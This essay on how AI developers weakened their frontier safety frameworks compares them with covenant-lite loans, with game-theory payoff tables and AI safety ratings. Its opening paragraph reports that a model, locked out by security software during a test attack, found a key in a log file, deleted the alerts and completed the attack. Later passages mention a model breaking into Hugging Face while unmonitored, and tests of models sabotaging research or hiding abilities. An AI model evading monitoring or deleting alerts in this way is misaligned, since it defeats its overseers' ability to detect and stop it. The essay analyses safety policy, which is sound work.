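The precaution was sensible, because the model succeeded in 12 of 15 test attacks on simulated computer networks, or 80%, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the detailed report on these tests, describes one attack in which security software locked the model out for setting off too many alerts. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the attack. OpenAI fixed the weakness, and the model kept trying similar methods without success.

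The dispute was about what a High rating required. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at this level against misaligned behavior, such as a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

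OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, it explained that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on substitute tests and its own experts' opinions.

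OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that can break into computers but soon loses track of its goal is less likely to do great damage on its own. Both sides can cite test results. The outside tester Irregular found that the model could not complete any of Irregular's hardest challenges, which require planning an attack over many stages. But OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Another tester, Apollo Research, gave the model 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, up from 0.66 for the previous coding model. Apollo's tasks were short and did not test whether the model could avoid detection.

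OpenAI's reading is less convincing as an account of what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. A little evidence from before the dispute supports OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, concluded that a High cyber rating would "probably" require misalignment safeguards when OpenAI used a model widely inside the company, so a careful reader with no stake in this release was not entirely sure. The Midas Project's best point is that if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, when the answer would still have had consequences.

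Courts made the final decision when Serta and its lenders disagreed about the meaning of "open market". Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a question about an AI framework before a model's release. California's attorney general can act after release, and each violation of the state's law carries a fine of up to $1 million. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

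The dispute resumed over a higher risk level in July 2026, when Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Calvin asking whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would put Critical-level safeguards in place before going further. Johnston thought "a plain reading" supported the Critical rating, partly because the model had operated independently for so long.

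The Hugging Face break-in, by a model that OpenAI had underestimated and left unmonitored, shows the weakness of making safeguards depend on an ability that the developer can't measure well. If the estimate is too low, the safeguards will be missing when the company needs them. The break-in does not prove that the February decision was wrong, because that decision concerned a different model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

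### Google and the updated Deep Think

Google's case is about when a developer must retest a model. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

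The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had also run further safety evaluations, which had cleared the update for launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week after the update, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro before it was announced, and that for seven days the public had access to a new frontier model but only to its predecessor's evaluations.

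That inference is plausible but unproven. A company can also raise scores by letting the same model reason for longer, and a release a week later doesn't show which model Deep Think was using. The account comes only from the Midas Project, a critic of these companies that made a mistake about the Grok 4.1 figure. A high score on abstract puzzles also isn't evidence that a model can help make weapons.

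Google's first answer is unconvincing even if true, because the promise, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on how much performance improves, not on whether the underlying model is new. A score that has more than doubled is hard to call anything but a material increase. A borrower that had just bought another company could not satisfy its lenders with last quarter's compliance certificate by saying it was still the same borrower. Google's second answer is better, because the framework called for further tests. But outsiders could not check the tests' scope or results, and Google mentioned them only when asked a second time.

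### What a number settles

xAI's limit made its breach easy to find. Anyone who could compare 71.9 with 50 could see that the model had failed, and xAI had published both figures itself. The critics of OpenAI and Google had a harder job. They had to interpret a policy, question a spokesperson or guess which model a product was using, and each company could answer that they had misunderstood.

xAI set a numerical limit but left open which results counted. The company discounted one model's failure because of that model's purpose, released another model with a setting that failed, and had no result for a multi-agent mode. Similarly, a borrower can use add-backs to change what counts as EBITDA while keeping the agreed limit on debt to EBITDA.

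Lenders try to prevent this with long, detailed definitions. xAI's one-sentence rule did not specify whether every setting had to pass, which instructions the model should have during the test, or who could change the grading. Its other numerical limit allowed xAI's models to answer no more than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but did not specify whether this included questions disguised to get past the safeguards. For Grok 4.1, the filter that screens such questions missed 3% of the plain ones about biology and 20% of the disguised ones. The model might still refuse a question that the filter misses, so these figures don't prove a breach, but they show how much the result could depend on whether disguised questions count.

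A precise threshold can also measure the wrong thing. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the company's thresholds nearly meaningless, because passing them is little evidence that a model is safe. A model could pass while lying under pressure on 49% of questions, and one that never lies could still help someone attack a power grid. OpenAI states its thresholds in words, which describe the dangers more directly but leave more to the company's own judgement.

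The better rule would probably combine the two. It would describe the danger in words, set a number for each test, and list the products and settings that must pass. xAI has moved the other way, and under its present framework a dishonesty rate of 71.9% would breach no stated limit. A critic would have to show that the company's overall judgement was unreasonable.

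## Whether competition explains both declines

Competition is the usual explanation for both declines. Moody's blames it for the loose tests in bank credit lines, and Anthropic gave it as the main reason for dropping its pause commitment. But competition works differently in the two cases. In lending, the borrower makes the promise and the lenders compete, so a lender can win business by asking for less. AI developers both make the promise and compete. Customers don't choose a chatbot because its maker has a weak pause commitment, so a developer that drops the commitment mainly gains time.

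### Two models of lending and one of an AI race

Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, assumes that bank managers worry about how investors judge them this year. A manager can hide a bad loan for a while by lending the borrower more money to keep up the interest payments. Investors see the bank's profits but not its lending policy, so a bank that tightens lending alone reports worse results and looks badly run. When a shock hurts many borrowers at once, investors forgive poor results more easily, and the banks all tighten together. Rajan found support for this in the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s.

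The model applies when managers have short horizons and investors can't see risk directly. Both assumptions fit Stein's account of fund managers who give up rights for yield. They may also fit AI, because outsiders can compare release dates and test scores more easily than dangers. If so, the model predicts that developers will tighten together after a visible accident. OpenAI tightened after one of its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic delayed a model later in the year, but said that no incident had prompted the delay.

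*Lending Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) explains looser lending standards without assuming short-sighted managers. In its model, each bank knows its own past borrowers but not other banks'. An unfamiliar applicant may have been rejected by another bank, so banks require collateral to deter bad risks. In a boom, many applicants are new to every bank, so an unfamiliar applicant is less likely to have been rejected elsewhere. Banks then compete for borrowers by dropping the collateral requirement. They lend more, earn less and become more exposed to a crisis, although the extra lending can still benefit the economy as a whole.

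This model fits covenant-lite loans less well. Many of these loans refinance companies that investors already know, and lenders gave up the quarterly test but kept the collateral. The model also has no obvious counterpart in AI, because developers don't use their frameworks to screen applicants.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity", which is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

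If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford only this much safety, up to a maximum of 1:

safety = lead over the next team ÷ enmity

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and would prefer a nearly 30% chance of a safe victory to certain defeat. The leader is secure only at 0.2, where its rival would have to give up all safety to catch up. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If enmity were 0.4, the leader could choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall to 50%.

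Adding teams can raise the danger, and so can better information about who is ahead. The second result is about knowing rivals' capabilities, so it isn't an argument against publishing safeguards.

In the model, the first team takes everything, safety always slows a team down, and teams can't make binding agreements. The first of these assumptions is the most doubtful. Developers have released one leading model after another without ending the race, and OpenAI could spend several weeks adding safeguards to Astra without dropping out. If no single release decides the race, a developer has more room for caution than the model implies.

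### Why two developers both drop a strict rule

A simpler game shows how competition could loosen a rule that both developers would like to keep. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives the first developer's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second keeps the rule | Second drops it |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps the rule | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First drops it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second developer keeps the rule, the first gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the second drops it, the first gets 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. The first developer therefore does better by dropping the rule whatever its rival does, and the same is true of the second. Both drop it and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it.

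Now suppose that someone charges 1.5 to any developer that drops the rule:

| | Second keeps the rule | Second drops it |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps the rule | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| First drops it | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Keeping the rule now pays 3 instead of 2.5, or 1 instead of 0.5, so both developers keep it. Nobody pays the charge.

Any charge above 1 would deter a developer who was certain to pay it. If payment isn't certain, the charge multiplied by the chance of having to pay it must exceed 1. A charge of 1.5 would work only if the enforcer acted more than two-thirds of the time. If the enforcer acted in only 11% of cases, as Bird and colleagues think lenders did, the charge would have to be more than 9.

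The charge must also apply to both developers. If it applies only to the first, the first keeps the rule and gets 1, while the second drops it and gets 4. The first would get 2 if there were no charge, so a company has a reason to oppose a law that doesn't bind its rivals.

Developers might keep their rules without a charge if they compete repeatedly, because each could threaten to drop its rule if the other did. But they would have to notice a rival's change quickly, which is easy when the rival amends a published policy and much harder when it quietly stops following one.

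### Who levies the charge

In lending, borrowers pay a higher interest rate for looser terms. Becker and Ivashina found that this premium almost disappeared as covenant-lite loans spread. Lenders set the premium themselves, so competition among them could easily drive it down.

A lender that drops the test should also bear the resulting losses, but a bank that arranges a loan and sells most of it avoids much of that loss. Regulators can penalize the bank instead. The American agencies tried to discourage weak terms with their 2013 guidance, but two of them have since withdrawn it.

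If anyone penalizes AI developers for weakening their safety frameworks, it will most likely be a government. California can already fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer can avoid the fine by weakening the framework first, so the fine does not penalize the weakening itself. It may even encourage vaguer promises, since a company can't easily breach a rule that depends on its own overall judgement.

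Customers, insurers or investors could also penalize a developer for changing the rule, if they cared enough about it and could tell when it had changed. Or the developers could agree among themselves to accept a penalty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, provided that well-funded companies in several countries stop together on verifiable terms. None has offered to stop first, and they left open what would start a pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes.

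The players in the game would talk this way if they preferred 3 to 2 but feared getting 1. A company that did not want to pause could also safely say this, because it would expect the condition never to be met.

### Google DeepMind's four versions

If competition loosened the frameworks, developers should have weakened their promises to pause and begun to mention rivals. Google DeepMind did both, although its first promise was already weak. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), if a model reached a warning level before the right safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests. That version had no clause about rivals.

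Nine months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) reduced the hold to something the response "may involve". The company also wrote that its adoption of the framework "may depend" on whether others adopted similar protocols. This clause was broader than OpenAI's or Anthropic's because it covered the whole framework and set no threshold for a rival to cross.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) removed both the hold and the "may depend" clause. It still sets conditions for further development, mainly adequate security, but doesn't specify what happens if a model doesn't meet them. When Google judges whether a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks is safe to release, it may now consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. If so, Google reasons, its own release probably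 adds little risk.

That reasoning is sound for one company acting alone, but if every developer follows it, the least protected model on the market becomes the standard for all of them, and no developer has to announce that it has lowered its own. For models that could automate AI research, Google judges its deployment safeguards by the model's own tendencies and the safeguards' strength, not by the same comparison.

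Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps this approach but narrows the rule at issue in the Deep Think dispute two months earlier. Under version 3.0, a material increase in performance was enough to require a new risk assessment. Under version 3.1, such an increase requires one only if Google also believes it could undermine the company's case that the risk is acceptable, so the Midas Project could no longer rely on a jump in test scores alone.

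Other changes in version 3.1 make the framework stricter. Google added lower thresholds that call for action before a risk becomes severe, and raised its security standard to cover insiders and well-funded criminal groups. A GovAI reviewer calls the update a "meaningful improvement" in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but criticizes Google for still not explaining who can block a deployment.

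### Meta's change from "Stop"

Meta's change looks more dramatic. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) had the heading "Stop development" for a model at its Critical level and "Do not release" for one at the High level. In April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* replaced these with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Meta recorded the change in a log at the end of the document, but its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new version "more rigorous" and does not mention the change.

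The obligations changed less than the headings did. Under the old text, Meta could resume development once it had identified adequate safeguards, whereas now it may continue only if safeguards are in place and it has confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Development of a model without such safeguards would presumably still have to wait.

Under the old text, if a model reached the Critical level, Meta would look for other obstacles to a catastrophe. If it found any, it could add them to the framework and move the model down to High. A borrower with a similar right could respond to a covenant breach by changing the ratio being tested. The table of thresholds in the 2026 version omits this reclassification step.

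Meta also made the thresholds easier to reach. A model used to be Critical only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning the attack would not happen without it. It can now be Critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to one.

Meta moved in the opposite direction from Google on rivals. Its first framework covered only harms that people could not already cause with existing tools, so Meta could in principle have used a rival's dangerous model to excuse its own. The new version compares each harm with what people could do without any general-purpose AI. If fear of falling behind were the whole explanation, Meta would have had little reason to give up that excuse.

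| Version | On pausing | On rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 1.0 (May 2024) | Would hold development or deployment, or take other steps | No clause |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 (February 2025) | Response "may involve" a hold | Adoption "may depend" on what others do |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 and 3.1 (September 2025, April 2026) | No explicit hold | Rivals' weaker safeguards can support a release |
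| Meta 1.1 (February 2025) | "Stop development" at Critical | Ignores harms already possible with existing tools |
| Meta 2 (April 2026) | "Develop with Mitigations" at Critical | Compares harms with a world without general-purpose AI |

The Future of Life Institute counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or voided their promises to pause. That is defensible as a count of changed texts, but the changes differ greatly in size. Anthropic gave up its general commitment, Google deleted a sentence that had only loosely bound it, Meta kept most of the condition under a softer name, and OpenAI still has its duty to halt.

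### More frameworks, covering more risks

Competition alone would not explain the growth in the number of frameworks. The 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found three developers with detailed frameworks, and the 2025 edition found twelve. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index still have no full framework: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France.

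The frameworks also cover more risks. Google has added manipulation and models escaping human control. Meta has added loss of control to its original two areas, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

Meta now gives numbers for some tests as well. If a model solves at least 75% of any category of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts, Meta treats it as High until it has done harder tests. That is a fairly sensitive alarm, since a model with an independent 13% chance on each attempt would succeed about 75% of the time:

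1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

Some of the other numbers are lenient. One of Meta's examples is a score of at least 40% on MASK. If this is the honesty score, a model could pass while lying on 60% of the questions, a rate that would have exceeded xAI's old limit.

Developers had reasons to write all this down even while competing. Meta and xAI had promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks, and American and European laws were about to require them. Writing a longer document also delays a developer much less than a pause would.

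Becker and Ivashina point out that covenant-lite loans have no fewer covenants than other loans, but their enforcement is weaker. The number of detailed AI safety frameworks could likewise grow while the one term that could stop a developer weakens.

### Poor tests and missing enforcers

Badly designed tests could also explain the loosening. If bad design were the main cause, lenders and developers would replace the tests and keep the consequences. Some lenders did this when they moved from net worth to cash-flow measures. Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous biology results and xAI's decision to stop counting role-play as lying also fit this explanation.

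But poor tests explain the rewritten thresholds better than the weaker promises to pause. A poor test is a reason to find a better one, and it doesn't explain why Google stopped mentioning a hold while keeping its early-warning tests, or why xAI replaced its number with an overall judgement.

If the cause is instead a shortage of people able to enforce a rule, terms should survive wherever one party has both the power and a reason to insist on them, and weaken elsewhere, however competitive the market is. Becker and Ivashina's evidence supports this for loans. A rival model by Billett and colleagues (2015) attributes covenant-lite lending to the kind of investor, because banks care more about a borrower's long-term results and are better at enforcing covenants. The number of investors makes no difference in that model, but it does in the data, which suggests that the difficulty of reaching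 agreement matters in itself.

When CLOs and mutual funds held 5% more of a loan, it was 3.2% more likely to be covenant-lite. It was also 2% less likely to require repayments before maturity and ran for 0.2 years longer, terms that also give lenders fewer chances to intervene. Competition for business might lead lenders to offer all of these terms, but it does not obviously explain why, among loans made at the same time, the terms vary with the number of investors.

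AI frameworks never had an outside enforcer with a lender's powers. This explains why developers faced so few consequences for loosening their promises, but not why they loosened them when they did, because it was as true in 2023 as in 2026.

If competition is the cause, developers should loosen their frameworks when rivals are close and tighten them when one developer has a clear lead or a law binds them all. Anthropic wrote its remaining duty to delay in almost exactly these terms. In lending, the best evidence is private credit, where large borrowers get looser tests than small ones even though both have only a few lenders.

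The companies' conduct gives mixed evidence. OpenAI paused work during the Astra episode and Anthropic postponed a training run, both while in a close race. Those delays were short, so competition may still prevent longer ones. A company also has a motive to blame its rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway.

The most plausible account combines these causes. With no one to enforce a promise, loosening it carried little penalty, and competition made loosening it attractive once models came near the thresholds and a pause became a real possibility. In lending, competition probably explains why the remaining terms were loose better than it explains why the quarterly test disappeared.

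### Where the analogy fails

Lenders can demand something in return for giving up a covenant, and those who accept a covenant-lite loan have agreed to the risk, even if they underprice it. The people whom a biological weapon or a cyberattack would harm have not agreed to bear that risk and are not paid for it.

This affects the game as well as the ethics. The payoffs assume that both developers would rather keep the rule together than drop it together. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, the developers might get 3.5 each when both drop the rule and 3 when both keep it, so they would not want an agreement. A charge of 1.5 for dropping the rule would also no longer be enough. If one developer dropped the rule, the other would get 2 after the charge by dropping it too, but only 1 by keeping it. The charge would have to exceed 2.5 for keeping the rule to be the better choice whatever the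 rival did.

Loan losses are also frequent enough to learn from. A fund with 500 loans and a default rate of 4% sees about 20 defaults a year, and can compare what it recovers with and without a test. AI thresholds concern events that may never have happened. Suppose a strict rule holds the chance of a catastrophe to 1% a year, and dropping it raises the chance to 2%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is

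0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% with the rule, and 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% without it.

Most developers would have a clean record for a decade whether they dropped the rule or kept it. A clean record after dropping the rule would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than the low default rates of covenant-lite loans in 2009, which were themselves hard to interpret.

Lenders can usually survive being wrong, because they can ask for more interest on the next loan if losses rise. No later price adjustment would make up for an AI catastrophe, so waiting for losses to show that a test was useful is much worse in AI.

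AI has some advantages over the loan market. A lender that has made a covenant-lite loan may be stuck with it for five years, while a developer can restore a strict rule in a day. More than 300 fund managers were buying leveraged loans in 2014, whereas only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. An agreement among these developers would be hard to verify and would have to cross national borders, but it would need far fewer participants.

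## Ratings: credit agencies and the AI Safety Index

Outsiders can penalize an AI developer for weakening its safety framework only if they notice the change. Loan investors have a similar problem with contracts that can run to 170 pages, and many rely on rating agencies. The agencies warned investors for years that loan terms were getting weaker, but the terms kept weakening. Several groups now grade AI developers too, but they have no record of past catastrophes to check their grades against, and nobody seems obliged to act on the results.

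### How a rating affects a loan

An agency such as S&P Global Ratings or Moody's rates a company's loans by estimating how likely the company is to default and how much its lenders would then recover. Investors widely use these ratings to set prices, according to S&P Global. Covenant Review (2026) reports that new loans rated double-B, which are among the safer leveraged loans, had an average interest margin of 2.75 percentage points in March 2026. The usual margin for leveraged loans is about four points.

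Ratings also affect who can hold a loan. CLOs own about two-thirds of the market, and a CLO's contract commonly limits loans rated CCC+ or lower to 7.5% of its pool. A company with such a rating probably needs favorable conditions to keep paying its debts. The CLO may exceed the limit but must count the excess at market price instead of face value.

Suppose a CLO holds $400 million of loans, including $28 million rated CCC+ or lower, so it is just within its limit of $30 million. It owes its bondholders $365 million, and its contract requires the loans to be worth at least 1.08 times that amount. It passes the test:

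400 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.096.

In a downturn, the agencies downgrade another $22 million of its loans to CCC+. The CLO now has $50 million of these loans, $20 million over the limit. If they trade at 60 cents on the dollar, the excess counts as only $12 million. The whole pool then counts as $392 million, and the CLO fails:

392 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.074.

Although no borrower has missed a payment, the CLO must now divert about $2 million of interest from its equity holders to repay its safest bonds and restore the ratio.

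This is much like a maintenance covenant, but the cost falls on the CLO's equity holders instead of the borrower. The CLO's manager has a reason to sell a weakening loan before it is downgraded, and the borrower may have to pay more the next time it borrows. But a downgrade, unlike a failed covenant test, doesn't give lenders the right to make the borrower negotiate.

Many borrowers are rated B-, only one step above the limit. Anderberg, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *U.S. Leveraged Finance And BSL CLO Quarterly* that 22% of the American and Canadian companies S&P rated below investment grade had a B- rating in March 2025. In 2020, S&P downgraded 27% of its B- companies to the CCC or CC level, and another 7% defaulted.

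### What the agencies said about covenant-lite loans

The agencies lowered their recovery estimates as covenant-lite loans spread, but they disagreed about how much the missing test mattered. *Cov-lite will lead to lower recoveries* reports that S&P at one point estimated recoveries on covenant-lite loans would be about 8–14% lower than for equivalent borrowers with full maintenance covenants. Moody's (2017) expected the test to make no difference to recoveries on first-lien loans, because loans with and without it had almost the same amount of debt ranking below them.

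S&P's recovery estimates for first-lien debt in general have since fallen to the low or mid-60s, compared with actual long-term recoveries of 75–80%. Anderberg and colleagues attribute the decline to companies having less debt that ranks below their first-lien loans. S&P Global Ratings (2024) also mentions the dominance of covenant-lite loans.

Moody's also scores the contracts themselves, from 1 for the strongest protection to 5 for the weakest. The average for loans reached a record low of 4.13 in the third quarter of 2018 and improved to 3.92 by early 2019, according to Hintze (2019), in *Moody's*. Derek Gluckman, a Moody's analyst, estimated that loans in 2007 would have scored 1 to 1.5 points better. Forbes' *Syndicated Leveraged Loan Covenant Quality Is At Record Weakness* reports that covenant quality was at a record low again by the last quarter of 2019.

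Gluckman's colleague Enam Hoque told Hintze that covenants hadn't mattered to investors in 2016, but that by 2019 everyone was discussing what effect weak ones would have. Gluckman still expected no significant improvement until losses were spreading across many companies and industries. He also said that once one contract included a weaker clause, the clause spread quickly to others.

The CLO limit depends on credit ratings, so a bad covenant score did not force anyone to sell. Bonds with the same credit rating can also have quite different covenant scores. *New Developments in Covenants* (Friedman, 2026) reports that among bonds Moody's rated B2 between January 2023 and March 2026, those of companies owned by private equity firms had an average covenant score of 4.47, compared with 4.09 for the others. Friedman, who leads covenant research at Moody's, finds that loose terms are very difficult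 to reverse once investors have accepted them.

Monthly changes in average scores can also be misleading. Covenant Review's average score for new loans worsened from 3.66 to 3.84 in March 2026, even though all eight borrowers had to tighten their terms that month. With so few loans, the average depended heavily on which companies borrowed and how loose their first drafts were.

### Borrowers pay for their ratings

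Moody's rates companies' debt, and most of those companies agree to pay for the rating before they receive it, according to a notice in Friedman's presentation. Critics say a strict agency could lose customers to a more lenient one. If so, agencies are tempted to loosen their standards, like lenders who drop a covenant to win a deal.

Moody's says it has policies to protect the independence of its ratings, and its analysts have openly criticized private equity firms, whose companies are a major source of new debt to rate. This is only weak evidence that its ratings are strict. A critical report does a borrower little harm, but a lower rating can raise its interest costs and deter investors, so an agency could criticize weak covenants and still give generous ratings.

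### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

AI developers do not pay for their grades in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to safety frameworks. The institute gathered evidence up to June 3 from public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best.

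The overall score is the average of a company's scores in the six areas, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Overall grade | Score, July 2026 | Score, July 2025 | Safety-framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | D- |
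| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | — | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | — | F |

One line of the 2026 report gives OpenAI a C+, but OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 needed for that grade. The older scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The institute has since added indicators and a new reviewer, so small changes in score mean little.

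Anthropic's score hardly changed in the year it gave up its general commitment to pause. The reviewers counted Anthropic among the four developers that had weakened their pledges to pause, and one wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Anthropic still received the best framework grade, because reviewers valued its detailed thresholds and provisions for outside review.

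Averaging makes such a change even harder to see in the overall score. If the reviewers had given Anthropic an F for its framework instead of a B-, its overall score would have fallen by about

2.7 ÷ 6 = 0.45,

to roughly 2.2, still ahead of Google DeepMind. Anyone who wants to know whether a developer still promises to pause has to read the text of the report as well as the grade.

The evidence also went out of date quickly. The reviewers saw version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since revised twice. They also finished before OpenAI rated Astra Critical. For xAI, the institute used the August 2025 framework, although the company had published a new one in December. This may not have affected xAI's grade much, since the new version kept the old limit on lying.

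### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, objects that the Index penalizes open models. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral says it publishes its models' weights so that businesses can decide how to adapt and deploy them and add the safety controls they need. It argues that open models allow independent scrutiny, and that letting a few companies decide in secret what is safe for everyone is also a risk.

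This is a fair objection to indicators that assume a developer controls how people use its model, but it does little to excuse Mistral's F for safety frameworks. Mistral promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework but hasn't. A developer that releases its weights can still test for dangerous abilities first, and has more reason to, because it can't recall the model afterwards.

Axios adds that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. These views may make the grades harsher overall, but they don't obviously explain the differences between companies.

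### Other ratings of safety frameworks

The nonprofit SaferAI grades only what companies promise in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its rivals' best practices would score 51%, so most developers could improve a great deal by copying terms others have already written.

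Stelling and colleagues publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can challenge any of them. The Index keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential and lets them decide how to weight each indicator. That makes its grades harder to check, but the reviewers can consider things a checklist would miss.

SaferAI's method has a different weakness, which is that a company gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, helped by promising a risk committee and annual outside audits. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. They also suggest that companies without the most advanced models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. Similarly, a company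 with little debt can easily accept a strict limit on borrowing.

The choice of method can change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta's text was more explicit. AI Lab Watch, a website that looked at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. An early scoring by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Meta 48%. These scores don't contradict each other, because they cover different things at different times, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression of Meta depending on which it was.

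SaferAI's scores also predate Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. Any agreement between the Index and SaferAI is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the Index uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks, though the Index's reviewers set their own grades.

### Who acts on a grade

The Future of Life Institute hopes that visible, comparable grades will put pressure on companies through their reputations. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the Index was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and pointed out that more than half had answered the survey. But answering a survey takes little effort, and Tegmark has an interest in the Index's success. The better frameworks of 2026 may have resulted more from the American and European laws that were about to apply than from the Index.

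No rule comparable to the CLO limit appears to oblige an investor to sell, an insurer to charge more or a customer to leave when a developer's grade in the Index falls. The institute's reviewers received summaries of the relevant laws in California, New York and Illinois. These laws cover what developers must publish and do, and none requires a minimum grade.

Customers might be the first to use the grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends the Index for comparing how suppliers govern themselves, but warns that a grade does not certify that a product is safe. It advises buyers to ask suppliers for recent test results and an explanation of any important change to their safety commitments. A large customer that made its contract depend on the answers would have some of a lender's power, but eWeek doesn't report that any customer has done so.

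### Checking grades against outcomes

Credit agencies can compare their ratings with thousands of past defaults. They can also check some of their other predictions. For example, when S&P gives a company rated below investment grade a negative outlook, it means to signal a one-in-three chance of a downgrade within a year. If it does this for 300 companies, it should later downgrade about 100. If the cases were independent, the standard deviation would be

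√(300 × ⅓ × ⅔) ≈ 8,

so a result below about 84 or above about 116 would suggest that the outlooks were wrong. In practice, downgrades come in waves during recessions, so one bad year proves little. But S&P has 24 years of records on B- companies, and on average it downgraded about 22% of them each year.

Moody's 2017 forecast of just over 60% for first-lien loans appears to have been about right on the general level. InvestmentNews later reported averages of 57% for loans without maintenance covenants and 66% for loans with them. Moody's had expected no gap between the two, but too few loans with strong covenants defaulted to show whether that was wrong.

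A long record is less useful when the product is new. Before the 2008 crisis, agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages, relying on data from years when house prices were mostly rising. Many of those securities then failed. Grades for AI developers could be wrong for the same reason if models that do their own research prove dangerous in ways that chatbots were not.

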